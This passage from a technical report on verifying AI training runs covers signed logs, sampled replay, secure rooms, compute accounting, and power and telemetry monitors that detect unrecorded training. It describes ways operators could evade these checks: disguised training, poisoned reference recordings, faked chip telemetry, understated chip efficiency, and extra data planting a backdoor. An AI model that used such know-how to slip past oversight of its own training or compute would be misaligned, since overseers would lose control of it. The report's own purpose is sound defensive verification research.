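These timing tests varied the number of passes through the data, so they give little idea of how long very large files take to hash. At an assumed speed of 1 gigabyte per second, hashing the 1-terabyte example model would take about 17 minutes. A hundred daily checkpoints would take 28 hours of processing spread over 100 days. That is trivial work for a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the conclusion drawn from the prototype, that the overhead is negligible, probably holds at this scale too.

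A bigger problem is how much trust the platform requires. It signs every record with a single key, and anyone who obtained it could sign false records. Verifiers also have to trust that nobody has broken out of the isolated environment, found a flaw in the interface or got past the outside login service. The prototype has no alarm for suspicious activity. Its developers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would make sense for small jobs. But the largest AI companies train on their own chips with their own code. If Company A ran the platform itself, it would hold the key, and the signature would prove only that Company A had made the record.

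The prototype also lacks a public log of the kind RFC 6962 describes. *AIBoMGen* leaves this to future work, along with automatic links between the records of successive models. Without such a log, whoever holds the key could replace a signed record with a new one, and a verifier who had never seen the original could not tell. Publishing roots to witnesses would make the replacement detectable without changing how the platform trains models. The paper contrasts its approach with Atlas, another research system, which writes to a permanent ledger but relies on protected areas inside processors. Researchers have repeatedly found ways for information to leak from such areas.

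### Signatures that outlast the record

Investigators may need a log entry years after the operator made it, and by then someone may have learned to forge the signature. This concern became more pressing on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office, ONCD, issued a joint statement on cryptography. The agencies confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes the agencies' conclusion that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

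On the same day, NSA (2026) used stronger language, writing that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The two statements are compatible, since a weakness can be serious over ten years without being an emergency this month. An industry expert quoted by ITPro attributed the difference to adversaries who collect encrypted data now to read it later.

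Nobody outside a small circle knows which algorithms are affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports security writer Bruce Schneier's claim that a reliable source told him of a break in P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Soghoian also reports Schneier's caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The claim remains unconfirmed, and experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

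RFC 6962 requires a log to sign its roots with either the P-256 elliptic curve or RSA, an older method. RFC 9162 replaces RSA with a second elliptic curve of similar size. A large enough quantum computer could break all three, whatever the AI companies have found. A log for AI training should therefore use the tree from these specifications with a different signature method.

If someone learned to forge the signatures, the log would lose only some of its protection. A forger could frame an honest operator by fabricating a conflicting root, and a dishonest operator caught with two genuine roots could blame a forger. The tree depends on hash functions, which quantum computers threaten much less and which NSA's release does not mention. If five witnesses had each stored the root 83 since 2027, a signature forged in 2035 would not alter their copies.

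Operators can also renew signatures. Before an algorithm fails, the operator and witnesses re-sign the old root with a stronger algorithm and have the result timestamped, which proves that the root existed while the old signature was still good. In its advisory, the NSA similarly tells organizations to reissue their certificates and re-sign software with new algorithms, and it specifies ML-DSA-87 for signatures, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

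ML-DSA might have weaknesses of its own. It is based on mathematical structures called lattices, on which Anthropic published new results in the same week. iTnews reports that an independent panel of cryptographers found the attack far short of compromising current standards. An operator could also sign each root with SLH-DSA, which FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes as a second line of defense based on different mathematics. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, as the tree already does, so it would add no new kind of weakness. Its signatures can be up to about 50 kilobytes each, but signing one root an hour would add less than half a gigabyte a year.

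Monitoring devices are harder to update than logs. NSA warns that the algorithms a device's hardware uses to check its software may be difficult to change during the device's life. A monitor installed in a data center in 2027 should therefore use post-quantum signatures from the start and have enough memory and processing power to run a replacement algorithm later.

### False entries

These measures can detect later changes to the log, but not an entry that was false when it was recorded. If Company A had named the wrong receiver in entry 3 from the beginning, the witnesses would still have signed the resulting root, and every later proof would have succeeded.

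The false entry would still be of some use to a verifier, because Company A could no longer change its account to fit new evidence. If Company B's records later showed that the file had arrived there, they would contradict Company A's signed and dated statement that the file had gone somewhere else.

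## How can an outsider check that a recorded training run is described truthfully?

The main way to catch an entry that was false from the start is replay, in which the verifier repeats a small part of the run and compares the result with the record. Repeating whole runs would cost far too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing so would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

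### Repeating part of a run

Suppose Company A divides the 100-day example run into 10,000 segments of 14.4 minutes and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. Replay then takes four steps:

1. Company A commits to its files by publishing hashes of every checkpoint, of the code and settings, and of the data it used in each segment.
2. The verifier picks segments at random. It has to wait until Company A has published the hashes, or the company could take care to record only the chosen segments truthfully.
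3. Company A brings the files for those segments into a secure room. A computer there checks them against the hashes, loads the checkpoint from the start of each segment and repeats the training steps.
4. The computer compares the weights it ends up with to the checkpoint Company A recorded.

A match shows that the recorded code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. It also supports the compute total in the log, because each segment takes 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP. If Company A understated its total as 4 × 10^26 FLOP, it could list only about 4,630 segments of this size, and at least one listed checkpoint would not follow from the one before it.

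Replay does not show when or where the chips did the work. A verifier also needs a way to check the weights the run started from. The sample log entry gives these as "None (trained from scratch)", which means the run began from random numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that operators produce these numbers with a public generator and a short seed, so that a verifier can reproduce them. Otherwise, a company could present weights from earlier, unrecorded training as random starting weights.

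Even without the optimizer state, ten thousand checkpoints of the example model take up at least 10 petabytes, a hundred times as much space as daily checkpoints.

### How many segments to repeat

If m of the N segments in the log are false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

The fraction m/N is the chance that a single random pick is false, so (1 − m/N)^k is the chance that all k picks are true. With 100 false segments among 10,000, each pick has a 99% chance of missing them. Three hundred picks all miss with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the verifier finds at least one with a probability of about 95%. (The formula allows the verifier to pick a segment twice. If it never does, the figure rises slightly, to 95.3%.)

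| False segments among 10,000 | Repeat 100 (1% of the run) | Repeat 300 (3%) | Repeat 1,000 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsehood but poor at detecting a single false segment. The number of segments a verifier must repeat depends on the share that are false, not on the size of the run, so using shorter segments greatly reduces the computation needed. Repeating 300 segments of 14.4 minutes takes 7.2 million chip-hours, which would take a room of 1,000 chips 300 days. If the segments lasted 8.64 seconds, the same room would need three days. However, the shorter segments would require storing a million checkpoints, which would fill an exabyte.

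To reduce storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints at closer intervals, and that the verifier then check some of the shorter pieces. This also reduces the verifier's share of the work, but an operator might be able to confine a falsehood to one or two pieces, which a small sample would probably miss.

The verifier draws its sample from recorded segments, so the formula says nothing about work left out of the log, however large k is.

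A 95% chance of detection may not be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya's working draft at MIRI, which proposes a verification system for rival states, uses a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. In a record-only regime, the verifier controls only the chance of detection. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, like California's, the expected penalty for a false record would be at most $950,000, which is tiny for a company that can afford 100,000 chips. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the loss of reputation.

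### From ownership disputes to rival states

Replaying AI training began as a way to settle disputes over who owned a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers log checkpoints and the order of their data during training. If somebody stole the model, the developer could produce this history, and an expert could recompute a few steps to check it. A thief with only the final weights would have to invent a history. According to their analysis, working backwards from the weights takes at least as much computation as training does.

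That argument assumes that a cheat wants to save computation. A company hiding something from a regulator has already paid for its training run and might be willing to pay as much again to conceal it. Shavit also notes that other researchers found ways to pass the original check with a false history.

Shavit adapted the idea for governments that want to check large training runs, including other governments' runs. In his scheme, software built into each chip copies the piece of the model in the chip's memory at random moments, on average once every ten days, and stores a hash of it. An inspector who later examines the chip can ask the operator for a training history that leads to exactly that piece. The snapshot connects the history to a physical chip, which proof-of-learning doesn't do.

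Shavit calculates that if an operator owned 100,000 chips as fast as those in the example cluster, inspectors would have to examine about 60 a year to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used in a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, they would have to examine 771 a year. Assuming there are 10 million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates that inspecting the whole world would take roughly 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

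These numbers look manageable, but the scheme is a design with several unsolved problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The software also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Choi and colleagues tested some of the checks by training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They found that a model does better on text it has just trained on than on text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore test a checkpoint on 1% of the data it was supposedly just trained on. If the operator made up the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the advantage is missing or too small.

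They also require the operator to derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one item would then reorder all the data, which makes it very hard to find a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. They calculate that the new tests, which cover every segment rather than a sample, would take 1.3% of the original training computation. For the example run, that is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 31 hours on the full cluster.

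The tests that need little computation can't detect extra data that the operator used but did not declare, because a verifier can't test a model on text it doesn't know about. In the experiments, replay revealed such additions even when they made up only 5% of a segment, as long as the extra data differed in kind from the rest. The weights also moved unusually far during the affected segments, so the verifier knew which ones to repeat. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. That might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

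The protocol's rule about the order of data also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the data in advance. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is now an important part of how developers train their leading models. The protocol also reveals all the data, code and weights to the verifier.

Cankaya's 2026 design tries to protect those secrets and does not rely on the operator or its chips to make the record. It uses network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. A simple glass splitter sends part of the light in an optical fiber to a device that hashes the data. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the device sends the verifier nothing but the hashes. The operator also keeps a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.

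The verifier's later challenges take place in a secure room inside the operator's facility. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check. If the data match their hashes but replay gives a different result, the two sides investigate. If the computers in the room give different results from one another, no result leaves the room and the discrepancy is investigated.

Some of the parts are ordinary commercial products. Cankaya cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, whose operator used 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic. But nobody has built the complete system yet, and it suits models that are answering customers better than models in training. When a model answers customers, the important traffic crosses the edge of a small group of servers, while during training most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. To check training, the taps would have to surround the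 entire cluster, which means replaying longer stretches of computation, or sit on its much faster internal links, where engineers are still testing whether tapping is practical.

### Why honest runs can disagree

Even if the operator has recorded everything truthfully, replaying the run may give slightly different weights. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A training run involves enormous numbers of such sums, which the chips split up and perform in parallel. The order can depend on the type and number of chips, the software, and which part of the work finishes first. Small differences then carry over into every later step.

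The early schemes therefore accept a replay that comes close enough. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the repeated and recorded weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and require the result to stay below a tolerance. Suppose the weights move 100 units in a segment and honest repeats end up as much as 2 units apart. The tolerance must then be at least 2% to avoid failing honest operators, but this lets through any false record that shifts the weights by less than 2 units. An operator whose replay falls just outside the limit can also blame the chips, and the verifier will have trouble disproving this.

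Software that fixes the order of every sum removes this excuse, because a replay then has to match bit for bit. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test of such software on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The researchers repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and all of them matched exactly. Accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training on the models they compared. Each step took 9% to 11% longer in these runs and 13% longer in a separate benchmark.

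*OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further by making an entire training run repeatable, from the random starting weights to the final checkpoint. Anyone can download the data and the checkpoints, saved every 100 steps, and repeat any step on an ordinary processor or several types of graphics chip. A single machine can also repeat steps that a cluster originally ran in parallel, so a verifier wouldn't need a cluster as large as the operator's. But the core multiplications run several times slower than with standard software. Part of the reason may be that *OPEN-1B* is designed to produce the same result on different kinds of hardware, while *ReplayAudit* measured a narrower task.

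All of these models are small. At two bytes per weight, the 1-terabyte example model has 500 billion weights, about 36 times as many as the largest model in *ReplayAudit*. Still, there are signs that large developers find exact repetition practical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the technical report on DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes software for exact repetition in detail.

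Reinforcement learning adds further overhead, because the model's own attempts must be repeatable too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first software for exactly repeatable answers reduced the output of a model with 8 billion weights by about 61.5%. A later version cut the loss to about 34%, and its developers extended the method to reinforcement learning. Another project reduces the loss by enforcing exactness only where someone needs it. That wouldn't help with replay, since the operator can't know which segments the verifier will pick.

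For the example run, a 10% slowdown would add ten days, or 24 million chip-hours. That is more than three times the chip-hours needed to repeat 300 segments, and the operator would use them whether or not the verifier checked anything. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Exact software could use up that whole allowance before the verifier repeated any steps.

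Cankaya instead proposes letting the operator use its normal fast software, provided that the order of sums doesn't depend on timing, and recording the details that determine the order, including the chip type, the software versions and how the operator divides work among the chips. The verifier then imitates the original rounding on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion weights answering prompts, using an emulator not yet optimized for speed. If it also worked for training, most of the extra computation would be for the few segments the verifier picks.

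*IMMACULATE* (2026), which deals with running models rather than training them, calls exact reproduction infeasible and instead checks that results stay within a permitted distance of a reference model. The successful replays in *ReplayAudit* and *OPEN-1B* suggest that exact reproduction is feasible, at least for operators willing to accept slower software. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on its own service for running models, relies on exact reproduction. Each operator must use one fixed type of chip and put down a deposit, and a challenger can settle a dispute by repeating the computation.

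### Who runs the check

The secure room in step 3 has to protect the operator's secrets without letting the operator control the answer. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Setting | What each side must trust | What could leak | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computers for each side | Its own computer, the guards and simple optical parts | Anything the verifier's computer can smuggle out | A design, with some parts on sale for other uses |
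| Secure areas on the chip | The chip's maker and the keys inside the chip | Anything an attacker can extract from the chip | Commercial products, and research systems for fine-tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software that produces the proof | Usually the model's layout | Demonstrations on models with up to 13 billion weights |

Shavit proposed running the checks on a separate cluster that both sides trust, cut off from all outside networks. A company and its own government could perhaps agree on one. Cankaya considers this unrealistic for rival states, because arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

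The 2026 design therefore puts at least three small clusters in the room. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. All of them receive the same files, and a result leaves the room only if every cluster produces it. In each cluster, a small, simple computer sends the heavy computation to fast commercial chips but withholds the result the operator claimed. A compromised chip can't fake a match without that result, so the verifier can use the same type of chip as the operator without having to trust it.

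The operator's main worry is that the verifier's machine could leak the secrets it handles. A hidden channel sending 1 kilobit per second would need about 250 years to send the example model, but only 24 seconds to send a page of text describing a valuable training method. Even a deliberate error that stops a result from leaving the room could reveal one bit, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

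Cankaya thinks the room could hold as few as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard. That seems optimistic for training. If each rack held 72 chips, repeating 300 of the 14.4-minute segments would take almost four years. With segments of 8.64 seconds, it would take two weeks.

In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. If the training run were replayed in such an area, the verifier could check the signature without seeing the weights.

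*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a system for auditing outsourced training. During fine-tuning, the system records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of layers, the stages through which a model processes data. The client later chooses a block and a range of steps, and the protected area recomputes only that block over those steps. The main training runs outside the protected area at ordinary speed.

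*Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern AI models in use, describes the underlying technology as ready for production and available from several infrastructure providers, but it found that Google and Amazon did not extend this protection to their main services for running models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any confidential service. It estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. That estimate is for running models, and a training run across 100,000 chips is a much larger task.

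Secure areas are vulnerable to physical tampering. Shavit writes that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signing mechanism, so that scheme includes inspections for damage. Cankaya adds that states are unlikely to trust chip makers to resist foreign governments or their own. Secure areas therefore seem adequate for a company and a domestic auditor who both trust the manufacturer, but not for the United States and China.

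A **zero-knowledge proof** lets an operator convince a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the hidden inputs, such as the weights. It needs no secure room or trusted chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows how such a proof could accompany a log entry. Each run comes with published hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the settings, followed by a proof for each pass through the data and a final proof tied to the hash of the finished weights.

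The obstacle is that the proofs take so long to produce. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a research system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same chip can do the ordinary computation, about 5 × 10^13 operations, in less than half a second, so the proof took more than a thousand times as long.

Customer requests are small, so producing proofs for a sample of them is practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

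Training steps process many more tokens than the zkLLM test did. Even the small GPT-2 model processed 491,520 tokens in each step, 240 times as many. If proving training takes a thousand times as much computation as doing it, proving 300 of the example run's 10,000 segments would take 30 times the computation of the entire run. If each segment lasted only 8.64 seconds, proving 300 of them would still take 30% of the run's computation.

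Proofs also work with whole numbers, whereas chips round fractions as they go. A proof can therefore confirm a close approximation of the original computation, but not the exact weights in the log, unless it also imitates every rounding step. Cankaya describes imitating the rounding inside a proof as an open problem. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. If such proofs were shown to work on a large training run, an operator could prove its entries to a rival state without letting anyone into the building.

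## How would a training run that nobody recorded be found?

Replay can't find a run that is missing from the log, so the verifier needs evidence from another source. It can compare the work done on known chips with the work the operator recorded, but it has nothing to measure on chips that nobody has listed. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network taps for known clusters and put undeclared chips out of scope. Most experiments so far have also concerned known chips.

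### Balancing the books

Compute accounting means adding up all the recorded work and comparing it with the most that the known chips could have done in the same period. Suppose that Company A had divided the example cluster's 100 days among several jobs instead of one run:

| Use | Chip-hours (invented) |
|---|---|
| Logged training runs | 150 million |
| Answering customers | 60 million |
| Small experiments | 18 million |
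| Repairs and idle time | 12 million |
| Total | 240 million |

These books balance, but the verifier's measurements of how the chips were used have errors. With an error of 2%, 4.8 million chip-hours might have gone to unrecorded work. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25. To rule out a run of that threshold size on this cluster, the verifier would need an error below about 1.2%, or below about 12% for the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

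The unexplained amount grows with time and with the number of clusters. Over a full year, 2% of the example cluster's work is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with ten such clusters could hide 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

An operator can also understate how fast its chips work. The example chips reach 40% of their peak speed. If Company A claimed that its software reached only 38%, it could log 100 days for work that took 95 and use the whole cluster for unrecorded training on the other five, which is enough time for 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Replay would help because the verifier could time the recorded work on the same type of chip, but a small group of chips won't reproduce the network delays of a 100,000-chip cluster.

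Cankaya lists resource accounting as one of the extra defenses in the MIRI design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, describes a version in which secure hardware attached to the chips would do the accounting, so an operator could prove it had not done certain work. That hardware is still in early design.

### What an electricity meter can and can't rule out

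An electricity meter owned by the verifier can help check the total number of operations, because every operation uses energy, but the amount of energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter would miss. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format (roughly, how many digits the chip keeps) and by a factor of almost 2 with the values of the numbers. A few operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore produce the same reading as many that each use little.

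The most hidden work that the meter can't exclude, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the period, is the smaller of these two limits:

Energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

Capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. If the declaration is honest, that work's energy per operation could be anywhere between r_low and r_high, while r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws, and g is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format.

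The measurements gave 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for the declared work, 0.51 for hidden work and about 0.26 for b. Published chip speeds gave a g of 2. If the declared work fills 42% of the chip, both limits come to 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden operations totalling 1.16 times the number the chip could perform in the whole period using the declared format.

That is a calculated worst case, which perhaps no real schedule of work could reach. But in a direct test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

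If the verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed, the worst case falls to 0.34. No method for checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without knowing it, the worst case stays at about 1. Further assumptions about the kind of work an operator would hide and the power an idle chip draws lower the figure to 0.059.

Even 0.059 of the example run's total would be 5.1 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU threshold. This is a rough indication, because the researchers measured single A100s with the chips' own energy counters and give no figure for a whole data center. Still, a power total seems far too imprecise to complete the accounts by itself.

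### Telling training from ordinary use

A verifier can instead check what kind of work the chips are doing. During inference, when a model answers customers, data passes forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The update's speed depends mainly on the chip's memory speed, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less power.

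Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of activity unrelated to AI. A program that learned from labelled examples distinguished between training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in those examples.

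They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth, the hardest to detect, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so it might do less well against a new one.

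The chips' own instruments can also provide evidence of a hidden run. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. Their detection program was correct about 98% of the time overall, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that it caught the hardest disguise only 42.6% of the time. Another weakness is that the operator's software supplies the readings, so a dishonest operator could replace them with old ones from permitted work.

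Programs that learn from examples can fail on a different set of workloads, even on the same type of chip. Kimpson tested two such programs, published by Gargiulo and Kulp, on new recordings from an H200. One labelled all the processing of customers' prompts as training. The other made that error only 2.4% of the time, but it missed every window of one kind of hidden training.

### Kimpson's monitor for permitted work

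Kimpson's own experiment, published in November 2026, therefore tested a monitor that needs no examples of training runs. It learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU running a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson trained the monitor on some recordings of this work and used others, made on a different day, to set the threshold for treating a reading as suspicious. The monitor scored the current in five-second windows, starting a new one each second, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work.

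The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training, including training hidden by five evasion strategies. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among periods of inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so only the other 141 clearly set off a new one.

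The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 100,000 chips in a cluster had this alarm rate, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or more than a quarter of a million a day.

A single alarm is a weak basis for such a figure. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one every two weeks to one every hour and a half. For the whole cluster, the range is roughly 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour. Alarms on different chips also might not be independent. A software update could set off thousands at once, and the verifier would have only one incident to investigate.

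The alarm also came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson tested the monitor on only 28 minutes of declared inference that day. It raised no alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the cluster. AI companies try to keep their chips busy, so a verifier would most need to know the alarm rate during inference. A program that Kimpson fitted to labelled examples of training raised three alarms in the same 28 minutes.

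For the whole cluster to produce only one false alarm a day, each chip could average only one every 270 years or so. Ignoring isolated alarms might be more realistic. An unlogged run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 1,160 of the example chips for the full 100 days, so alarms lasting hours on hundreds of neighboring chips would be much stronger evidence than a one-minute alarm on a single chip. Kimpson didn't test this, and an operator could spread the work thinly over more chips.

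False alarms at least show that something needs attention. If an operator trains during the reference recordings, the monitor can instead fail silently. When training made up just 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed the hardest hidden run entirely. The same can happen without any cheating. In another test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle periods, but those the monitor learned from did not. The monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes.

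A verifier can check for such failures by running some known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, since it flagged only 0.17% of known training. But the monitor whose threshold was set on recordings containing 5% training flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised kind. The test therefore has to use training that resembles what the operator might be hiding, and the verifier may not know what that is.

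The recordings also have to cover everything the operator does over several days. In a rougher check, references made from a few minutes of inference on one day flagged 29% of inference from other days. A company serving dozens of models would have much more to declare than Kimpson did. An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI.

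### One meter for the whole site

Fewer meters would mean fewer false alarms. Chips training one model together usually all compute at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that uses a method from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it drifts.

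In five-minute observations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1% of observations where no training took place. This is about three false alarms a day for an entire site, which inspectors could handle. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the program detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

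All of these power readings came from a simulation, however, and the researchers had to assume how strongly inference would make the power fluctuate. Other machinery with a similar rhythm also triggers the program. The method works only for training in which the chips keep in step, so it might miss training in which they rarely exchange results.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference could become harder to tell apart as the two converge. It adds that developers can increasingly improve a model's performance by giving it more computation while it answers, so a log of training runs alone would be a weaker guide to what a model can do.

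### Making hidden training impractical

Some proposals would restrict a cluster so that it could run models for customers but could hardly train them. A record-only body couldn't impose such restrictions, but it could record which operators had accepted them. Those operators would have a stronger case that their logs were complete.

The AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, proposes one such restriction in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Racks of chips normally have one network for exchanging training updates and another for customers' requests. The plan would remove the training network. Since the remaining network is also fast, a verifier would have to limit its speed.

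Limiting each rack to 10 megabytes per second would probably leave enough room for text, because a rack answering customers sends and receives a roughly estimated few megabytes per second. At that limit, an update the size of the 1-terabyte example model would take 28 hours to leave the rack, compared with 80 seconds on the 100-gigabit link described earlier.

The main doubt is whether developers could train with much less communication. The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed updates 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. With the same compression, an update to the example model would shrink from 2 terabytes (at four bytes per weight) to 14 gigabytes and take 23 minutes to send. If each step took 10 seconds, the racks would compute for 5 minutes between updates, so training would run between five and six times slower, which would be expensive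 but not impossible. However, Covenant-72B used only about 20 copies of the model in parallel, while the example cluster would have about 1,400 racks, and there is little evidence on how well the method works at that scale.

Video is another difficulty, because models that generate or process it need much faster connections. Incoming data also matters, because a monitored cluster could generate training data for a model being trained on unlisted chips elsewhere and receive the model's updated weights over the same link.

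Regular memory wipes would make training over slow links harder still, because each rack would lose whatever it had learned since the last wipe. The verifier needs proof that the operator has really erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, an engineering company's account of its first experiments, describes how this could work:

1. The verifier sends a short seed, from which the operator's machine computes enough numbers to fill its entire memory.
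2. The verifier asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
3. The machine has time to look up a number but not to compute it again, so it can answer reliably only if the numbers really do fill its memory.

The engineers wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. They then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and calculated that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A 1-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, which suggests that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours. Nobody has yet run the test on a GB200, and the engineers had to correct their first results, which left out part of the security requirement.

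At 10 megabytes per second, a rack could send at most 864 gigabytes between daily wipes, less than one copy of the example model. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take 3% of the rack's time, but a 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work, so designers would have to move the disks out of the racks. They would also need a faster, separately checked connection for reloading the approved model after each wipe, because reloading it over the slow link would take 28 hours. The operator would have to wipe all connected machines at once, including network switches, because otherwise it could keep data by moving it between machines.

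Reuter and colleagues proposed a different test in 2026, called compartmentalization. The operator commits to a fixed model and fixed code. It must then be able to reproduce each output from that model, that code and a small input, using limited computation. This is easy for inference, since even a million tokens of text take up only about 2 megabytes. The verifier needs to check only the sizes and whether the reproduced outputs match the originals, so the operator can keep its code and weights secret.

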